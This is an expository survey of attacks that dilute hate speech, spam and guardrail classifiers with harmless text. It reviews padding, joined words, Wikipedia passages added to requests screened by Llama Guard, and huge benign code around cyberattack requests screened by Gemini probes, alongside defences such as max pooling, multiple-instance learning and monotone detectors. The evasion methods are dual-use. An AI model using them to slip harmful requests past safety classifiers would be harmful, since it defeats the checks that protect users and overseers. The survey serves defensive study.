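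The researchers also built a detector that combined an LSTM with a network trained to undo misspellings. It resisted character changes better than BERT, but distractors reduced its recall on the Wikipedia comments from 0.894 to 0.810. The researchers suggest that the LSTM may be the reason for this drop, since BERT relies entirely on attention, but they leave the question open.

### Training on padded text

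Retraining on padded examples works by making the added words weaker evidence that a text is harmless. In the naive Bayes example, "love" made up 1 in 1,000 words of hateful text and 11 in 1,000 words of ordinary text. Suppose developers add padding to the training texts until it makes up half the words in each class, and 20 in every 1,000 words of padding are "love". The rate of "love" becomes 10.5 per 1,000 words in hateful text and 15.5 in ordinary text, and its weight shrinks from −2.4 to −0.39.

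If the toy detector's other weights stay the same, "I hate you love" now scores 0.80 and the detector catches it. But the score of "I love you" rises from 0.06 to 0.31, because "love" is now only weak evidence that the sentence is friendly. That is still below the threshold, but longer ordinary texts with a few doubtful words might exceed it.

Adding harmless words only to the unwanted class can make a filter less precise. Graham-Cumming reports that Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. Precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. The filter had begun to treat everyday words as signs of spam, so it blocked more legitimate mail.

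Lowd and Meek also padded only the spam and had better results. Before retraining, their attacks reduced the amount of blocked spam by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for logistic regression. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much of the padded spam as they had of the original, and they did no worse on unpadded spam. However, the new attacks used the same kind of word list as the retraining data. Lowd and Meek say the defence depends on retraining the filter faster than spammers find new words.

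Retraining can also make a detector worse on unaltered text. When Kurita and colleagues trained BERT on distractors and character changes together, its F1 on unaltered text fell from 0.685 to 0.653 on the Wikipedia comments and from 0.730 to 0.685 on the tweets. These figures don't show how much of each drop came from the distractors and how much from the character changes.

More varied padding might teach a detector to ignore irrelevant text in general, instead of a particular list of words. Maini and colleagues tried something like this by training on reviews in which two thirds of the text came from random Wikipedia sentences. With 10,000 film reviews, the accuracies were:

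| Network | Trained on plain reviews | Trained with Wikipedia text on both sides | Trained with Wikipedia text in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without pooling | 86.6% | 50.3% | 85.9% |
| Mean pooling | 87.1% | 84.1% | 84.8% |
| Max pooling | 87.8% | 86.0% | 87.2% |
| Attention | 89.0% | 86.7% | 87.1% |

Even mean pooling did fairly well, so training can compensate for a lot of dilution. The LSTM without pooling never learned to find a review in the middle of the text, and did no better than guessing. All the networks did considerably worse with only 1,000 training reviews, which matters for hate speech because labelled examples are often scarce. Wikipedia sentences are close to neutral about films, so these results don't show whether the networks would learn to ignore praise at the end of a bad review.

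Moh, Moh and Khieu (2020), in *No "Love" Lost*, argue that detectors can withstand altered text without significant retraining. Their defense uses the attacker's need to preserve the message's meaning to reverse the alteration. When words have been added, the defense has to identify which ones are padding. That should be feasible for a string of unrelated nouns, but it is much harder for a harmless sentence that could belong to the post.

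### Harmless context in newer systems

Recent measurements show that irrelevant text affects the output of many language models, even though these models use attention throughout and can take word order and grammar into account.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two open models from OpenAI, all of which screen requests to a chatbot. Each model judged 6,795 harmful requests, with and without harmless Wikipedia passages. The passages changed the verdict in 3% to 24% of cases, depending on the model, with an average of 10.9%. In an average of 72% of these changes, the model recognised the request as harmful without the passages but passed it with them.

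A single passage was enough to cause most of the changes, and for three of the five models further passages made almost no difference. If simple dilution were the cause, more text would do more damage, so the researchers conclude that length is probably not the main cause. The format may matter more, because developers usually train and test such models on plain requests without documents attached. Asking the models to reason for longer, or telling them about the added context, helped only slightly.

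In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave Llama-3, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral numbered lists of sentences and asked which were hateful, offensive or toxic. When they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, all three models found fewer of the harmful sentences. The models usually did best when the harmful sentences came near the beginning of the list, and they recognised explicit abuse more reliably than implied abuse.

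Precision fell too, but adding harmless sentences lowers the precision of any detector that sometimes flags them. The drop in recall is more informative, although part of it may come from the models flagging sentences less readily. When Llama-3 judged sentences from the hate speech dataset one at a time, it caught 89% of the hateful ones, but it flagged 71% of all sentences when only 38% were hateful. In the lists, the share of sentences that the models flagged was much closer to the share that were harmful, but they often flagged the wrong ones.

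The lists consisted of unrelated sentences, and finding every harmful sentence in a list is harder than deciding whether a post contains any. The models were also fairly small (7 or 8 billion parameters) and are now old. These results are therefore weak evidence of how the best current models would handle one insult in a friendly post.

The clearest recent evidence on pooling comes from Google DeepMind. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes, which are small classifiers that read the internal activations of a larger model. The probes looked for requests for help with cyberattacks. In the long tests, the researchers surrounded or followed such requests with huge amounts of harmless code, or put the code first. They also ran Gemini models as detectors in their own right:

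| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long texts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Max pooling | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within short windows, then the maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
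| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

These results match the toy example. Mean pooling failed almost completely, and attention failed nearly as badly because of the volume of harmless text. Training on long texts fixed the attention probe but took 22 times as much compute. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better on the long attacks than on the short ones, while the smaller Flash Lite missed more than half of the long ones, so susceptibility to dilution varies a lot even within a model family.

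This test was extreme, because its long harmless texts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, whereas the 2018 padding had at most 50 words. It was also about cyberattacks rather than hate speech, and nobody knows how closely the figures would carry over.

Max pooling missed almost nothing but flagged far more harmless texts, because each additional token is another chance for a high score. If a detector wrongly flags each harmless passage with 0.1% probability, independently of the others, it will wrongly flag about 9.5% of harmless 100-passage texts. Kramár and colleagues reduced these false alarms by applying attention within windows of ten tokens and taking the highest window score.

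Developers can do something similar with an ordinary BERT-type detector. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), which measures toxicity in peer review comments, splits long comments into overlapping windows of 510 tokens and labels a comment toxic if any window is toxic. Because the windows overlap, a toxic passage of up to about 250 tokens always fits inside at least one of them, so harmless paragraphs elsewhere in the comment can't dilute it. But a short insult followed by 30 harmless words fits in a single window, so the detector still scores them together.

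## Should harmless words ever cancel hateful ones?

The repairs described so far make harmless words count for less. Gröndahl and colleagues argue that harmless words shouldn't count at all, and that most detectors are wrong in principle. Their argument has four steps:

1. A text is hateful if it contains hateful material, even if most of the text is harmless.
2. Adding harmless material removes none of the hateful material.
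3. A classifier weighs the whole text, so enough harmless material will outweigh the hateful part.
4. Classification is therefore the wrong approach. A detector should look for the presence of hateful material and ignore its proportion.

The argument assumes that the two classes are asymmetric, in that hateful words make an ordinary text hateful but harmless words don't make a hateful text ordinary. Gröndahl and colleagues state the second half of this claim in two ways. When they introduce the attack, they write that adding non-hateful material to hate speech "may not change its status". In their conclusions, they write that hate speech "should not be transformed into ordinary speech by adding benign material". The first version is more cautious and is true, but the argument depends on the second, stronger one.

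### Four additions to "I hate you"

| Text | Is it still hostile? |
|---|---|
| "I hate you gasket plinth" | Yes |
| "I hate you, just kidding" | It depends |
| "'I hate you' is a cruel thing to say" | No |
| "I do not hate you" | No |

All four texts keep the words "I", "hate" and "you" in their original order, yet two of the texts are no longer hostile.

No single meaning of "hateful material" makes both of the first two steps true. If it means certain words, adding other words never removes it, but a text can contain those words without being hateful, as the quotation shows. If it means a hateful statement by the writer, any text that contains it is hateful, but added words can turn the statement into something else.

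Adding "gasket plinth" to "I hate you" doesn't change the statement, because the added words have no grammatical or logical connection to it. Adding fifty such words wouldn't change it either. Gröndahl and colleagues had this case in mind, and here they are right that the proportion of harmless to hateful words shouldn't matter.

"Just kidding" is harder to judge. Between friends it can retract the hostility, but after a threat against a religious group it may only be an excuse. Röttger and colleagues left humour out of HateCheck because there was no agreement across their interviews and the research literature on when a joke is hateful. It also makes practical sense to give the phrase little weight, because anyone can add it to anything and a detector that sees only the text has no information about who is talking to whom.

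Negation can also make a positive statement hateful. HateCheck has 140 hateful sentences of this kind, for example ones denying that the lives of some group matter. Every word in such a sentence may be harmless, so a detector that looked only for hateful words could miss it. Perspective caught 96.4% of these sentences in December 2020.

Adding hateful words to harmless text also doesn't always make it hateful. A complaint about cruelty can quote "I hate you" without becoming hateful. Adding a curse word to a friendly sentence doesn't make it hateful either, although it raised Perspective's scores.

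So class asymmetry holds for unrelated additions but not for those that change what the writer is saying. A detector should disregard the amount of harmless text and consider whether it changes the meaning of the rest.

Some text classifiers can't be swayed by added harmless words. For example, a program that flags every text containing "hate" will still flag a text however much padding is added. Gröndahl and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that, in principle, enough material typical of one class can force any text classifier to predict that class. Their claim is true of detectors that average over the text or give harmless words negative weights, but developers can change how these detectors combine evidence without giving up classification.

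Gröndahl and colleagues also suggest treating hate speech as an anomaly, an unusual variant of ordinary speech, but they don't propose a design. Harmless words could dilute an anomaly score for a whole text just as they dilute other scores. An anomaly detector could also flag harmless texts, since plenty of unusual writing isn't hateful.

### Looking for hateful words

The simplest detector that follows from the argument is a keyword list. If "hate" is on the list, the detector flags "I hate you" whatever comes after it. Gröndahl and colleagues recommend reconsidering such lists for this reason, although they acknowledge that lists alone perform worse than n-gram models. They also recommend ignoring single curse words, which cause false positives. That leaves the few words that are hateful in nearly every use. Even slurs have harmless uses, such as when members of the targeted group reclaim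 them.

An audit of the live-streaming site Twitch shows what can happen when a real system relies heavily on such words. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent more than 107,000 comments to AutoMod, Twitch's moderation tool for live chat, through channels only they could see. AutoMod uses machine learning, not just a keyword list. Some messages, most containing slurs, never reached AutoMod, and the researchers suspect a blocklist removed them first.

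At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments. On two collections of implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes and insinuation, it caught only about 7%. The researchers then replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur in 110 offensive, slur-free comments that AutoMod had missed, and it caught all of them.

AutoMod also blocked many harmless messages. The researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases that weren't slurs and had GPT-4o write inoffensive messages around them, some educational and some empowering. It blocked 89.5% of these messages at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest one. Twitch's own rules allow sensitive words in an empowering context "when such intent is clear".

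These percentages describe difficult material rather than everyday chat. One of the four datasets consists of text that people wrote to fool hate speech detectors, and AutoMod passed 84% of the harmless comments across the whole audit. But the pattern also appears outside Twitch. Shukla and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of commercial moderation services by Hartmann and colleagues, in which most services missed implicit hate and were too strict with counter-speech, which quotes or mentions hate to oppose it.

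AutoMod did resist one kind of padding. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful comments when the researchers sent only those, and the same 35 when they alternated them with 100 harmless ones. It evidently checks each message separately, so surrounding a hateful message with harmless ones doesn't help it get through.

### Scoring each part separately

A detector can apply the same idea within a text by scoring each part and keeping the highest score. Suppose someone writes "I hate you. I love trains." The toy detector introduced earlier gives the whole text a score of 0.29, because "love" outweighs "hate". Scored separately, the two sentences get 0.86 and 0.02, so the detector keeps 0.86 and flags the text.

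Scoring parts of a text separately works only if the split separates the padding from the insult, and "I hate you love" has no obvious place to split. The hostility can also depend on two parts together. HateCheck has 133 texts in which a pronoun links hate across sentences, typically an insult to "them" followed by a sentence that names the group. Perspective caught all 133 when it scored each text whole. If the sentences were scored separately, the insult would not be tied to a group, and the sentence naming the group might not contain an insult.

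Splitting also creates a training problem, since the training data usually have one label for each text and none for its parts. Multiple-instance learning is a way around this. It treats a text as a bag of parts and assumes that the bag is positive if at least one part is. If pⱼ is the probability that part j is hateful, then:

P(text is hateful) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If two parts of a text have probabilities of 0.86 and 0.02, the combined probability is 1 − 0.14 × 0.98, or about 0.86. Adding a harmless part can't lower the result, because each factor in the product is at most 1. Training adjusts the model until the combined probabilities fit the labels of the whole texts.

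Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, tested this on spam. They sorted 36,674 emails by date into 11 groups, trained their filters on one group and tested them on the next. They then added up to 500 words typical of legitimate email to half of the spam messages in each test. The simplest version of their method cut each email in half. Another version sorted its words into three parts: words typical of spam, neutral words, and words typical of legitimate email. The table shows the share of spam each filter caught, with precision held at 0.9:

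| Filter | No words added | 500 words added |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, whole email | 0.984 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression, whole email | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Multiple-instance, email cut in half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Multiple-instance, words sorted by type | 0.963 | 0.927 |

Only half of the spam had added words, so the losses on those messages were roughly twice as large as the table suggests.

Cutting emails in half helped until there were enough added words to outweigh the spam in both halves. It was also easy to get around, since spreading the added words through the message a few at a time lowered recall from 0.673 to 0.506. Sorting the words did much better because a word's position in the email doesn't matter. The added words end up in the legitimate part and leave the spam part unchanged.

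Even this version was vulnerable to an attacker who knew everything about the filter. When every spam message contained all the legitimate words the filter used, recall fell to 0.743. Logistic regression did far worse, with a recall of 0.057, but Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

Sorting the words protects against padding by separating them from their context, and for hate speech this separation is a more basic drawback. Sorting puts "hate" in one part and "do not" in another, so "I do not hate you" yields much the same hateful part as "I hate you".

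Jorgensen and colleagues also tried keeping only the spam part. Added words then had no effect, but the filter never caught more than 75.7% of the spam. A logistic regression restricted to spam words reached at most 72.3%. Innocent words had evidently helped the filters recognise legitimate email, which let them be stricter with the rest.

### Detectors whose scores can only rise

Harmless words can't cancel hateful ones in a monotone detector, because adding words never lowers its score. The simplest example is a logistic regression with no negative weights. Training resets any weight that falls below zero to zero. The bias has to be negative, or the detector would flag every text.

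Write f(x) for the score of a text x, t for the threshold, and x + a for the same text with added words a. Monotone means that f(x + a) ≥ f(x) for every x and every a. Two lines give both the benefit and the cost:

- If the detector flags x, then f(x + a) ≥ f(x) ≥ t, so it still flags the text whatever anyone adds.
- If a turns x into counter-speech, for instance by condemning it, then f(x + a) ≥ t still holds, so the detector flags the counter-speech.

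The benefit and the drawback come from the same inequality, so better training can't separate them. A different design doesn't help either, because *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that every classifier robust to additions is equivalent to a monotone one, given suitable processing of its features. A hate speech detector must therefore either stop flagging a sentence when certain words are added, or flag every condemnation that contains the sentence.

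To make the toy detector monotone, replace the negative weights of "love" and the unknown token with zero:

| Text | Original score | Monotone score |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| "I hate you love" | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| "I love you" | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| "I do not hate you" | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| "Ihateyou love" | 0.03 | 0.27 |

In a monotonic detector, "love" can't lower a text's hate score. This stops attackers from using the word to disguise an insult, but it also moves "I love you" closer to the threshold for hate speech. "Ihateyou love" still passes, because monotonicity protects only against added words, and this attack also deletes spaces.

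In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) measured the benefit and the drawback on two collections of email. They assumed the attacker could see the filter's weights and would add the most innocent words first.

| Emails | Filter | Accuracy without attack | Recall without attack | Added words that free all spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Ordinary | 96.5% | 0.993 | 7 |
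| 2006 | Non-negative | 82.6% | 0.820 | No number is enough |
| 2007 | Ordinary | 99.7% | 0.999 | 4 |
| 2007 | Non-negative | 93.6% | 0.940 | No number is enough |

The non-negative filters are immune, but they make many more mistakes on ordinary email. The error rate rose from 3.5% to 17.4% on the 2006 emails and from 0.3% to 6.4% on the 2007 ones. About two thirds of the 2006 emails were spam, so a program that blocked everything would have been 66% accurate, not far below the non-negative filter's 82.6%.

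Fleshman and colleagues also tried non-negative weights on a neural network that detects malicious programs. Adding an unused section to malicious files let 95.4% of them evade the original network but only 0.6% evade the new one. In theory the second figure should have been zero, but the network padded short files with a special symbol, which it had learned to count as slight evidence of malice. Lengthening a file displaced some of these symbols, so the attack removed a suspicious feature as well as adding new ones.

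Adding harmless words to a text can easily lower a detector's hate score, even when none of the detector's weights are negative. If a detector uses word pairs, changing "I hate you" to "I hate dear you" removes the pair "hate you". If it processes only the first few hundred tokens, enough padding at the start pushes the insult out of range.

Non-negative weights also don't carry over directly to detectors with more than two classes, such as hateful, offensive and neither. These detectors usually choose the class with the highest score. Fleshman and colleagues point out that an attacker can then raise another class's score without lowering that of the right one.

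Research on malware has recently reduced the loss of accuracy. According to Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, an earlier monotone detector by Incer and colleagues (2018) had a detection rate about 13% lower, which Incer and colleagues regarded as the cost of security. Herzog and colleagues built a detector for Android apps that works in three steps:

1. A network turns each feature of an app, such as a permission it requests, into a list of numbers, without regard to the other features.
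2. Max pooling keeps the highest number at each position in these lists.
3. A final layer with no negative weights turns the result into a score.

Adding a feature can raise the highest numbers but never lower them, and the final layer can't turn an increase into a decrease. None of five kinds of attack, each able to add as many as 100 pieces of harmless code, got a malicious app past this detector. Herzog and colleagues also report state-of-the-art performance on unaltered apps.

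This is encouraging for malware, but the guarantee depends on the first step, which converts each feature to numbers independently of the others. That is reasonable for an app, whose features are an unordered set. In a sentence, however, "not" has to affect how the detector treats "hate". A transformer allows this, but an added word can then change the numbers for "hate", so the guarantee no longer holds, even with max pooling and non-negative weights at the end.

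Context also matters more in detecting hate speech than in detecting malware. A malicious program usually stays malicious whatever code surrounds it, but the words around a hateful statement can show that the writer is quoting or denying it. People do this all the time, often because they are the targets.

### The cost for negation and counter-speech

HateCheck gives an idea of how large this cost can be. One test has sentences that negate a hateful statement, for example by saying that no member of a group deserves to die. Two others contain counter-speech, which either quotes a hateful statement or refers to it directly, as in telling someone to stop calling a group disgusting. None of these sentences is hateful. The table shows the percentage that each detector got right:

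| Test | Sentences | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, Founta tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated hate | 133 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 173 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 141 | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |

Perspective was the best of the four at catching hate, but it wrongly flagged 389 of these 447 harmless sentences. SiftNinja's high scores mean little because it flagged hardly anything.

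None of these detectors is known to be monotone, so the results don't directly measure the drawbacks of monotonicity. They show what happens when the words around a hateful phrase have too little influence. A monotone detector could do even worse on quotations. If it caught 98.6% of a set of hateful sentences, as Perspective did with plainly stated hatred, it would have to flag at least 98.6% of the texts that quote those sentences in full, even if the texts condemn them.

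Several people interviewed for HateCheck raised this problem. One described the moderation system catching quotations that people post to call out the speaker. Röttger and colleagues warn that such errors undermine efforts to fight hate speech.

Newer language models do much better. The four models that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.953 on HateCheck, so each made at most about 110 errors on the 1,165 harmless sentences. Even if all of those errors were on the 447 sentences on negation and counter-speech, each model got at least three quarters of them right, compared with 13% for Perspective. Some of the improvement may come from the models having seen HateCheck in training.

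*Not-in-Perspective* (Alexiou and Mertoguno, 2026) tries to make an existing detector handle negation without retraining it. A program inserted "not" before the most toxic words in toxic comments, producing two test sets of 382 and 418 comments. Perspective still rated nearly all of them toxic, with an accuracy of 0.3% on each set. The study cites web pages accessed in April 2022, so the tests may reflect an older version of Perspective.

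Their repair splits a comment into negated and non-negated segments and has Perspective score each one. If a negated segment's score s is above 0.5, the repair replaces it with 1 − s. It then averages the segment scores, weighted by word count. One test comment calls people who disagree about climate change "not an idiot". Adding the "not" had lowered Perspective's score for the whole comment only from 0.95 to 0.80, and "not an idiot" alone scored 0.93. Replacing 0.93 with 0.07 and averaging lowered the comment's score to 0.11.

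The two best versions of the repair correctly passed between 82% and 87% of the negated comments. But the test sets contain nothing the detector should flag, so a program that passed every comment would score 100%. Inserting "not" also sometimes produces a sentence nobody would write, or leaves something offensive in the comment.

Part of the effect comes from the averaging. Averaging alone, without reversing any scores, gave the climate comment a score of 0.20, well below the threshold of 0.5. Because the average weights each segment by its word count, a long harmless segment can dilute a short insult, so the fix for negation makes the detector vulnerable to padding again.

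Attackers can also exploit the reversal. As described, a negation can extend past a comma, so the repair might treat "I am not joking, you are an idiot" as a denial of the insult. Because attackers can put "not" anywhere, a detector that lets it cancel an insult needs to identify correctly what it applies to.

Fleshman and colleagues suggest running a constrained model alongside an ordinary one and switching to the constrained model during an attack. For hate speech, comparing the two models on each post may be more useful. If a monotone detector flags a post and a language model clears it, the post could be counter-speech, a denial, or hate speech padded with harmless words. The added words matter most in these cases, and a platform could send such posts to a human reviewer instead of removing them automatically.

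## What the attacks show about spurious word cues

The success of these attacks only partly supports the claim that detectors rely on spurious cues, meaning words that affect the prediction but have no bearing on whether a text is hateful. People often treat it as proof, but how far it supports the claim depends on what "spurious" means.

### Three meanings of "spurious"

An unstable cue is correlated with the label in the training data but not in the texts the detector processes later. If most tweets about football in a training set are abusive, a detector can learn to treat the word "football" as a sign of abuse, a cue that will fail on ordinary sports talk.

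An irrelevant cue is a feature that affects a model's prediction but not the true label. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give the example of a director's name in a film review. Replacing "Spielberg" with another name doesn't make a favourable review unfavourable, so it shouldn't change the model's prediction.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a much broader view in *Competency Problems*. They argue that if a task requires understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label by itself. Every correlation between one word and a label is then spurious, and every such word is a single-word cue. "Amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader wouldn't decide on that word alone.

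Their statistical test for such cues is simple. With two equally common labels, let p be the share of a word's n occurrences that come with one of the labels. Then:

z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

A word with p = 0.55 has a z of 1 after 100 occurrences, which could easily be chance, but a z of 10 after 10,000. A small bias in how people collect texts can move p this far from 0.5. If half the reviews containing "amazing" are unfavourable and collectors discard one in five of those, about 56% of the rest will be favourable, however many they collect. A great many words will therefore fail the test in a large dataset.

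By this standard "hate" is as spurious as "love", because it also appears in harmless sentences such as "I do not hate you". Gardner and colleagues accept that using "amazing" is sensible when the goal is to classify reviews accurately, but they object to it when the goal is to find out whether a machine understands language. A platform running a filter mostly wants accurate classification.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows that a word can predict the label without affecting it, and can affect the label without predicting it. If a group of reviewers likes pizza, the word "pizza" predicts praise, although changing the dish wouldn't change the sentiment of any given review. For the opposite case, suppose these four sentences are equally common:

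| Sentence | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| "The pizza was great" | Positive |
| "The pizza wasn't great" | Negative |
| "The pizza was disappointing" | Negative |
| "The pizza wasn't disappointing" | Positive |

"Great" and "wasn't" each appear once with each label, so neither word alone predicts the label. Yet changing either one reverses it. Eisenstein concludes that statistics can't identify the dangerous correlations without some knowledge of the task.

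Joshi and colleagues draw a distinction that is useful for hate speech. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that replacing it with something else that fits the context would change the label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it to a text with a different label would produce the label in question. "Spielberg" is low on both. "Not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a good model has to use it and makes mistakes only if it ignores the rest of the sentence. "Hate" in "I hate you" is similar. Most verbs that could replace it would make the sentence harmless, but adding "hate" to a complaint about the weather wouldn't make the complaint hate speech.

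### The usual inference

The argument from the attacks to spurious cues has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The edit leaves the true label unchanged.
2. The edit lowers the detector's score.
3. Therefore the detector relies on a spurious cue.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Turning off the lights stops a person from reading "I hate you" without changing what the sentence means, but that doesn't show that the reader had relied on a spurious cue. The premises show only that the detector responded to something the edit changed. The edit may have hidden real evidence, or added a word that is real evidence in other texts.

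The added words may also have made the text so unusual that the detector fails for some other reason. Joshi and colleagues found an example in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models tend to answer "yes" when the two sentences share most of their words. On one set of pairs designed to exploit this tendency, RoBERTa-large got 56.2% right. On pairs from its usual dataset with similarly high overlap, where the answer was also "no", it got 93.6% right. The harder set also used grammar that was rare in training, such as passives, so the low score can't measure reliance on shared words alone. Tweets with fifty stray words at the end are also rare in training, so the same problem applies to the detector's errors on them.

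### Deleted spaces hide real evidence

In the toy detector introduced earlier, deleting the spaces in "I hate you" lowers the sum z by 3.1, from 1.8 to −1.3. The detector no longer recognizes "hate" and "you", which accounts for 2.8 of the fall, and the unknown token's weight of −0.3 accounts for the rest. About 90% of the fall therefore comes from losing valid evidence.

Both premises are true here, assuming readers can still decipher "Ihateyou", but the conclusion is mostly false. The attack shows that the detector depends on recognising word forms, which is a serious weakness. The remedy is to restore the word boundaries. Rebalancing the training data until "hate" no longer predicted hate speech would make the detector worse.

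The remaining 0.3 is a better candidate for a spurious cue, because a word's absence from a vocabulary has nothing to do with hostility. Joining the words of harmless texts too can reveal such a cue. When Wunderlin did this, German Perspective flagged most of the joined texts, hateful or not. Unreadable text evidently counted as a sign of hostility, so this spurious cue worked against the attacker.

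### Added words are evidence in the wrong place

"Love" is harder to classify. It is probably a stable cue in normal use, since people mostly use it in friendly texts, but it becomes unstable when attackers add it to hateful ones. It is irrelevant in "I hate you love", where removing it leaves the hostility unchanged, but highly relevant in "I love you", where replacing it with "hate" reverses the meaning. Both "love" and "hate" are single-word cues wherever they appear.

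The toy detector's weight of −2.4 for "love" may therefore be a fair summary of how people use the word. The problem is that the detector adds this weight to the total regardless of context.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can come to rely too much on a word that is sometimes necessary. The training data may make the word seem more strongly tied to one label than it is, or the model may fail to learn how the word interacts with others. Balancing the data addresses only the first problem. In their experiments on natural language inference, balancing didn't make models equally accurate with and without such features, and removing the features from the models' internal representations significantly reduced performance. Making a detector ignore "love" would similarly discard useful evidence.

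Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, also separate evidence from shortcuts. One language model proposes surface patterns, and a statistical test keeps those that correlate with a label. A language model then edits texts to remove each pattern while preserving the true label, and the researchers check whether the classifier's prediction changes. In two collections of film reviews, sentiment words correlated strongly with the label, with odds ratios of about 5. Yet removing the patterns did not significantly change BERT's predictions for any of the 13 they could test. They had expected this, because sentiment words correlate with the label simply as a result of the task measuring sentiment.

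This somewhat supports treating "love" as legitimate evidence. But the edited reviews had to keep their sentiment, so other words must still have expressed it. The test shows that BERT didn't depend on particular words, but it can't show how a stray "love" after a hostile sentence would affect its prediction.

### Cues that really are spurious

There is good evidence of spurious cues in hate speech detection, but most of it comes from tests other than these attacks. For example, the 2018 neural network correctly let through 89% of offensive but non-hateful tweets because it associated unknown words with ordinary speech. Its training collection had only 2,435 tweets, so many common words were missing from its vocabulary. A larger vocabulary would have changed the network's inputs without changing what any tweet meant. Because the spurious cue produced correct answers, the result looked like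 a success until Gröndahl and colleagues investigated.

Topic words can also be spurious cues. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined the dataset that supplied the racism and sexism tweets used to train two of the seven 2018 detectors. Its creators had searched Twitter for terms likely to turn up abuse, and many of the tweets they found were arguments about whether women should be football commentators. As a result, "football", "commentator" and "sport" occurred almost exclusively in abusive tweets.

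Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this collection and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive. Removing 25 topic words from the collection lowered the classifier's macro F1 on it from 80.5 to 74.7. Another bias was that a single account had posted 99% of the racist tweets, so a detector could do well by recognising that person's favourite subjects.

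The best-known spurious cues are names of groups. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) found that early toxicity models gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic Wikipedia comments in the training data but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

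They added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that used such terms. To check that the benefit didn't come only from having more data, they trained a control model with 4,620 random passages instead. They measured the result by AUC, the probability that a random toxic text scores higher than a random harmless one. On 77,000 template sentences about groups, AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 with the chosen passages and fell to 0.946 with the random ones, while on ordinary comments it barely changed.

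HateCheck measures the same problem with harmless sentences that mention protected groups. The table shows the percentage that each detector correctly passed:

| Test | Sentences | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, Founta tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statements, such as "I live with two" members of a group | 126 | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Positive statements, such as "I love" and a group | 189 | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |

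The BERT model trained on the Davidson tweets flagged 78% of the positive statements, nearly the same share as of the neutral ones. "Love" and other kind words hardly lowered the rate, even where they applied directly to the group. The Davidson tweets were collected by searching for known hateful phrases, so they probably seldom included group names in friendly sentences. SiftNinja again scored perfectly because it flags so little.

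However, whether a sentence is hate speech often depends on the group it names. Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022), in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, point out that "Artists are parasites" is insulting but doesn't break typical hate speech policies, because they don't protect professions. The same sentence about immigrants does break them. The group's name is therefore often necessary for the label, but it is a mistake to treat it as sufficient.

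Spurious word cues are difficult to remove. Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT and RoBERTa relied on ten surface patterns when judging toxicity in a large set of online comments, six of which contained group names. One repair, retraining the last layer on balanced examples, raised BERT's accuracy on the worst combination of group and label from 59.0% to 71.8%, but lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. Another repair passed more harmless comments about each of the eight groups when it targeted these patterns instead of individual insult words, but it also missed more toxic comments about each group. Ravuru and Srivastava often removed several patterns in one edit, so the effect they measured for any single pattern is an upper limit.

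*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) takes a similar approach for chatbots. It describes a classifier that screens requests and is trained on pairs that share a topic and sensitive words and differ only in intent. A word such as "malware" then appears in both harmful and harmless requests, so the classifier can't determine the label from that word alone.

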